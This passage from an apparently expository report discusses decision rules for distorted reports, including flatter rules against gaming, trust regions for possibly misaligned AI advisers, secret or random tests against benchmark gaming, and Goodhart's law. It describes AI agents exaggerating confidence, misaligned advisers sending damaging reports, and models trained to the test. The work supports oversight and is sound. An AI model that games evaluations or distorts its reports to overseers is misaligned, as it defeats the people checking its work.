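Several reporters would have no incentive to misreport if honesty continued to earn the highest score in every situation they later met. Qiu and colleagues' first theorem comes closest to guaranteeing this, but it assumes that agents share starting beliefs and do not collude. Even then, an agent has no reason to reveal a fault that it alone can detect. Comparing reports can reward agents for sharing what others also partly know, but a developer who wants a model's unique knowledge still needs another way to check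 it.

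## How much should a decision rule rely on reports it expects to be distorted?

A decision maker that can neither pay for honest reports nor check the ones it gets can still choose how strongly reports affect its decision. In the approval example, the coordinator did this by raising the bar for agents whose stake it knew exactly. A decision maker that knows less about the agents' stakes can respond less to every report, cap extreme reports, or leave reporters uncertain about the rule.

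### Using less of the data on purpose

Suppose a company divides computing time among many agents. Each agent reports how much it needs, and the company allocates

allocation = *β* × report

where *β* is the slope of the rule. We measure every quantity from its average, so a typical agent reports 0 and gets the standard amount. Agents want more time, so they exaggerate more when their reports count for more. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe this with a model whose simplest version is

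report = *η* + *βγ*

where *η* is the agent's true need and *γ* is its ability to game the rule. If all agents gamed equally well, the company could subtract the same amount from every report and lose nothing. But when agents differ, a high report can come from real need or from skilled exaggeration.

Let *η* and *γ* be independent, each with a variance of 1. The average squared gap between an agent's allocation and its need is then

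(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴

The first term is the cost of responding too little to real need, and the second is the damage from gaming.

| How the company sets the slope | Slope | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reports | 0 | 1 |
| Uses data from before anyone gamed the rule | 1 | 1 |
| Refits the rule until it matches the gamed data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best slope | 0.59 | 0.29 |

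A company that takes reports at face value does no better than one that ignores them. If it notices the gaming and refits its rule, the slope that best fits the new data is 1/(1 + *β*²), where *β* is the previous slope. Starting from 1, the slope moves to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and eventually settles at 0.68.

The company can still improve on a slope of 0.68 by lowering it slightly. Because 0.68 already fits the data as well as possible, a small reduction barely worsens the fit. It also gives agents less reason to exaggerate, so their reports become more informative.

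Most of the improvement in this example comes from allowing for gaming, and commitment adds only a little. If the standard deviation of gaming ability were 2 instead of 1, a slope of 1 would give an error of 4, four times the error from ignoring the reports. The refitted slope would be 0.50, with an error of 0.50, and the best slope would be 0.42, with an error of 0.46. As long as need and gaming ability are unrelated, the best slope is more than about 79% of the refitted slope, however severe the gaming. Commitment can matter far more when the agents with the least need are the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik found an extreme case in which the refitted rule is barely better than ignoring the data and the committed rule is almost perfect.

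Their advice reverses if the decision maker values gaming ability itself. For example, a college may want students who are good at preparing for tests. With the numbers above, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the decision maker wants to measure, the best slope is steeper than the refitted one.

#### Why the commitment is hard to keep

After agents have reported under a slope of 0.59, a slope of 0.74 fits their reports best. Switching to it would cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26. But agents who expect the switch will exaggerate more, and if the company keeps refitting, the slope will return to 0.68.

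An AI system that retrains on recent data can break the commitment without anyone deciding to. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles at a stable rule, meaning one that best fits the data it produces. According to a survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining usually finds such a rule quickly, while finding the best rule requires much stronger assumptions. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) shows that the best rule may not be the one that best fits the data it produces. An engineer who checked the slope of 0.59 against recent reports would therefore think it was a mistake.

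Competition makes commitment even harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose out to rivals that use them fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the refitted rule as a prediction of what competing firms will do, and suggest that a government might have to intervene to get firms to use the flatter one.

#### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a similar idea on 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers first paid people to change particular habits, to learn how hard each was to fake. They then offered people money if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to fake than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to fake than measures of how much someone's habits varied.

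The researchers adjusted their rule for these costs. When they told people how the rules worked, standard rules lost an average of 23% of their predictive performance, while the adjusted rule lost about 8%. For the same reason, a coordinator should give an agent's stated confidence less weight than test results that the agent cannot easily fake.

### Capping what an adviser can say

A flatter rule works when the decision maker knows roughly how reporters will exaggerate, but sometimes it knows only that an adviser might be misaligned. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, assume that the adviser reports its true belief with a known probability *α* and otherwise might report anything. The decision maker chooses the rule with the best guaranteed result, allowing for the most damaging reports a misaligned adviser could send.

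The best rule provably amounts to a trust region, a set of beliefs that the decision maker accepts as stated. If the adviser reports a belief outside the region, the decision maker acts as if it had reported the closest belief on the boundary. For a yes-or-no question, the region is a range of probabilities, and the rule replaces any report outside the range with the nearest endpoint.

In their example, a doctor decides whether to order more tests after an AI has read the patient's X-ray. The patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, both kinds of mistake are equally costly, and the doctor has separate evidence from an interview. If the doctor's and the AI's beliefs are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, the lower end of the trust region is

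[√((1 − *α*)(1 + 2*α*)) − (1 − *α*)] / (2*α*)

and the upper end is 1 minus this figure.

| Chance that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor accepts as stated |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None (the doctor ignores the AI) |
| 60% | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.08 to 0.92 |

Suppose the AI has a 75% chance of being aligned and reports a 98% chance that the patient is sick, while the interview alone suggests 30%. Combining the two at face value gives 95%, so the doctor would order tests. Clipping the AI's report to 64% first lowers the combined estimate to 43%, and the doctor would not order tests.

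#### When advice is worthless

For a yes-or-no question, advice is worthless if the adviser's chance of being aligned is one half or less. Suppose that chance is 40%, the adviser knows the answer, and yes and no are equally likely. If a misaligned adviser gives the wrong answer five times out of six, the advice is right 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss. A misaligned adviser can't make the advice this useless when the chance of alignment is above one half.

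The threshold can be lower when there are more possible answers. If a database fault has four equally likely causes and the adviser knows the right one, a 30% chance that the adviser is aligned is enough to justify following its advice, because it will name the right cause at least 30% of the time, compared with 25% for a guess. With *N* possible answers, the threshold lies between 1/*N* and one half, depending on what the adviser knows.

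Clipping doesn't help a decision maker that has only two options and no evidence of its own. In the approval example, a successful repair was worth $600 more than calling the engineer, and a failed one $1,400 less. Suppose half of all repairs would succeed and the adviser knows which. Compared with calling the engineer every time, following an aligned adviser gains an average of $300 per request, and following the worst misaligned one loses $700. The coordinator should follow the advice completely if the chance of alignment is above 70%, and otherwise ignore it.

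The flatter slope works only if the doctor promises to keep using it, but a trust region needs no such promise. A misaligned adviser does the most damage by mixing its false reports with the extreme reports that an aligned adviser would send, in such a way that the boundary of the region is exactly the right belief for the doctor to hold after seeing an extreme report. The doctor therefore has no reason to abandon the rule later.

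The decision maker must know the chance that the adviser is aligned, which no test can currently measure with confidence. Planning for the worst also wastes information if the adviser's motive is predictable. For example, if an agent wants the rollback to run, the coordinator does not need to clip its low reports on the rollback.

A designer can limit what an AI knows instead of how much its advice counts. In the model in *Friend or Foe* (2025), a designer who gives enough weight to the worst case does best by giving the AI no information about individual patients.

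### Keeping reporters guessing

Many companies try to prevent gaming by keeping their rules secret and updating them from time to time. Björkegren and colleagues point out that people can learn a secret rule from others, that the law may require companies to explain it, and that a company may take years to discover that people have gamed it.

Companies may also keep more secret than they need to. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that revealing part of a rule causes gaming only under narrow conditions: people must be able to change the characteristic it concerns, the change must be worthwhile for them, and it must improve their score without making them more deserving of a favourable decision.

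#### Random tests

Randomness can help when an evaluator cannot test everything that matters. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, considers an evaluator whose tests cover only some of the skills AI models need. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, developers will train their models for the tested skills. The researchers proved that no fixed set of tests can guarantee the best model for society.

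Suppose the evaluator instead keeps its tests private and picks one at random. The developer then does best to train for everything it thinks might come up, including skills the evaluator cannot test. How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. If it correctly guesses that the evaluator tests only a few skills, it will still train for only those.

A score based on one test is very noisy. Using *k* tests per round divides the variance of the score by about *k*, but it also shows developers *k* tests each time. After *t* rounds, the researchers' upper limit on the resulting harm is proportional to

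*kt*/(*kt* + *F*)

where *F* is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 tasks, an evaluator that reveals four per round reaches half the maximum after 100 rounds, and one that reveals 32 gets there after 13.

The evaluator can counter this by finding gaps in its tests, for instance through users' complaints, and filling them. In simulations based on 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the harm kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its tests, but rose and then fell if it did.

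Keeping tests secret may not be enough on its own to reduce gaming. In another simulation, reported in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), private tests reduced gaming by different amounts across 13 benchmarks. The reduction came from tests that weighted skills differently from the public ones.

#### Strict tests in a known order

Randomness can be counterproductive when candidates fake results instead of improving. *Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) describes European banks that reported one safety ratio every quarter and another every month. Some banks sold liquid assets just before the end of the quarter to improve the first ratio, then bought them back to satisfy the second.

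In Qiu and Shan's model, a candidate must pass two tests and can spend resources to change its apparent qualities before each one. The tester wants to pass as many qualified candidates as possible without passing any unqualified ones. Qiu and Shan proved that the best design uses tests stricter than the true requirements, in a fixed order that candidates know in advance. For a given pair of tests, a fixed order lets more candidates of both kinds pass than a random order does. Making the tests stricter then excludes the unqualified candidates and still passes more qualified ones than a random order would.

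The tester can do even better by talking to candidates first, perhaps through a chatbot. Qiu and Shan constructed two procedures that each exclude every unqualified candidate and between them admit every qualified one. Candidates only have to say which procedure they want.

The two papers reach different conclusions because they assume different kinds of preparation. In Truong and colleagues' paper, developers improve their models when they train for a test, so uncertainty spreads that improvement over more skills. The candidates in Qiu and Shan's paper only change how they look. An agent that overstates its confidence is more like those candidates, which favours a strict, known standard like the raised bar.

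### When a distorted proxy becomes useless or harmful

A proxy that tracks its goal well overall can still fail among the highest scores. Suppose a coordinator has 1,000 possible repairs whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its estimates are exact except for ten repairs, where a software error adds 10 to the estimate regardless of quality. The 100 repairs with the highest estimates have an average quality of about 0.91. The top ten are all errors, and their average quality is about 0.5, the same as if the coordinator had chosen at random. If the error affected only worthless repairs, the top ten would have an average quality of 0, much worse than random.

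*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies this problem when the proxy is the goal plus an error. Its main results assume that the error is independent of the goal, as in the first version of the example. The outcome depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large values of the goal.

| Goal | Error | What happens to the goal as the decision maker selects higher scores |
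|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed | Normally distributed | It keeps improving |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | It improves, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law (very large errors are fairly common) | It improves, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with fewer large values | It keeps improving, and the proxy becomes almost perfect |

For the third case, the paper gives a rough limit on how selective a decision maker should be. If the correlation between proxy and goal is *ρ*, choosing a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half the options. Choosing only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

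*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) takes these results to suggest that the relative frequency of extreme values matters most, although the proofs cover only particular distributions.

#### Errors that depend on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. They also separate three outcomes:

- **Benign:** the proxy says less and less about the goal among the highest scores, but choosing higher scores still pushes the goal towards its maximum.
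- **Weak:** the goal stays below its maximum however high the scores.
- **Strong:** the goal falls towards its minimum.

The first row of the table is benign under these definitions, and the second and third are weak. The earlier paper called the third row strong because, among the selected options, those with higher scores tend to be worse.

When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the outcome remains benign even if they are related, provided the goal varies more than the error. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is negative if worse options tend to have larger errors. When the decision maker accepts only very high scores, raising the minimum score by 1 raises the average goal by about

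(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0, the formula gives 0.8. The condition on the variances matters because with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25. In that case, choosing options with higher scores means choosing worse options, even though extreme errors are rare.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome combines a power-law error with a goal that is usually low when the error is large. Doubling an already high minimum score cuts the average goal to about a quarter if the probability density of an error of size *x* falls as 1/*x*³, and to an eighth if it falls as 1/*x*⁴. In this example, making large errors rarer makes the average goal fall faster as the minimum rises, because a large error is then a stronger sign of a low goal.

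A system can also produce damaging errors by changing the people it serves. The earlier paper simulated a recommendation system chosen by a measure that underestimated how far users' tastes would shift towards what they had already seen. The measure correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Of 100,000 versions of the system, the one that scored highest on the measure had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

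#### When reporters choose the errors

These results apply only partly to strategic reporters. Majka and El-Mhamdi did not model adversaries, and they left combining several proxies for later work.

The main difference is that reporters change their errors when the rule changes. In the computing-time example, the variance of the exaggeration is *β*², which is 0.04 at a slope of 0.2 and 1 at a slope of 1. An operator who measured the errors at a low slope would badly underestimate them at a high one.

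The results about extreme errors also matter less when reports have limits. They could apply to estimates in hours or dollars, which have no fixed maximum, but a probability can't exceed 1, so agents who exaggerate heavily all report values near 1. If good and bad agents all report 1, their reports are useless for choosing between them. If mainly the bad agents report 1, the reports are harmful, as in Prakash's simulation of agents that rated themselves.

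Which reporters exaggerate therefore matters most. Under the reserve report, only agents that deserved approval inflated their reports, so the inflation did no harm. Combining reports can reduce distortions that are unrelated to each other, but not a distortion that most reporters share.

An operator should therefore check how well the highest-ranked options turn out, rather than rely on the overall correlation between past reports and results. For this check, it should use reports that agents sent after they learned the current rule.
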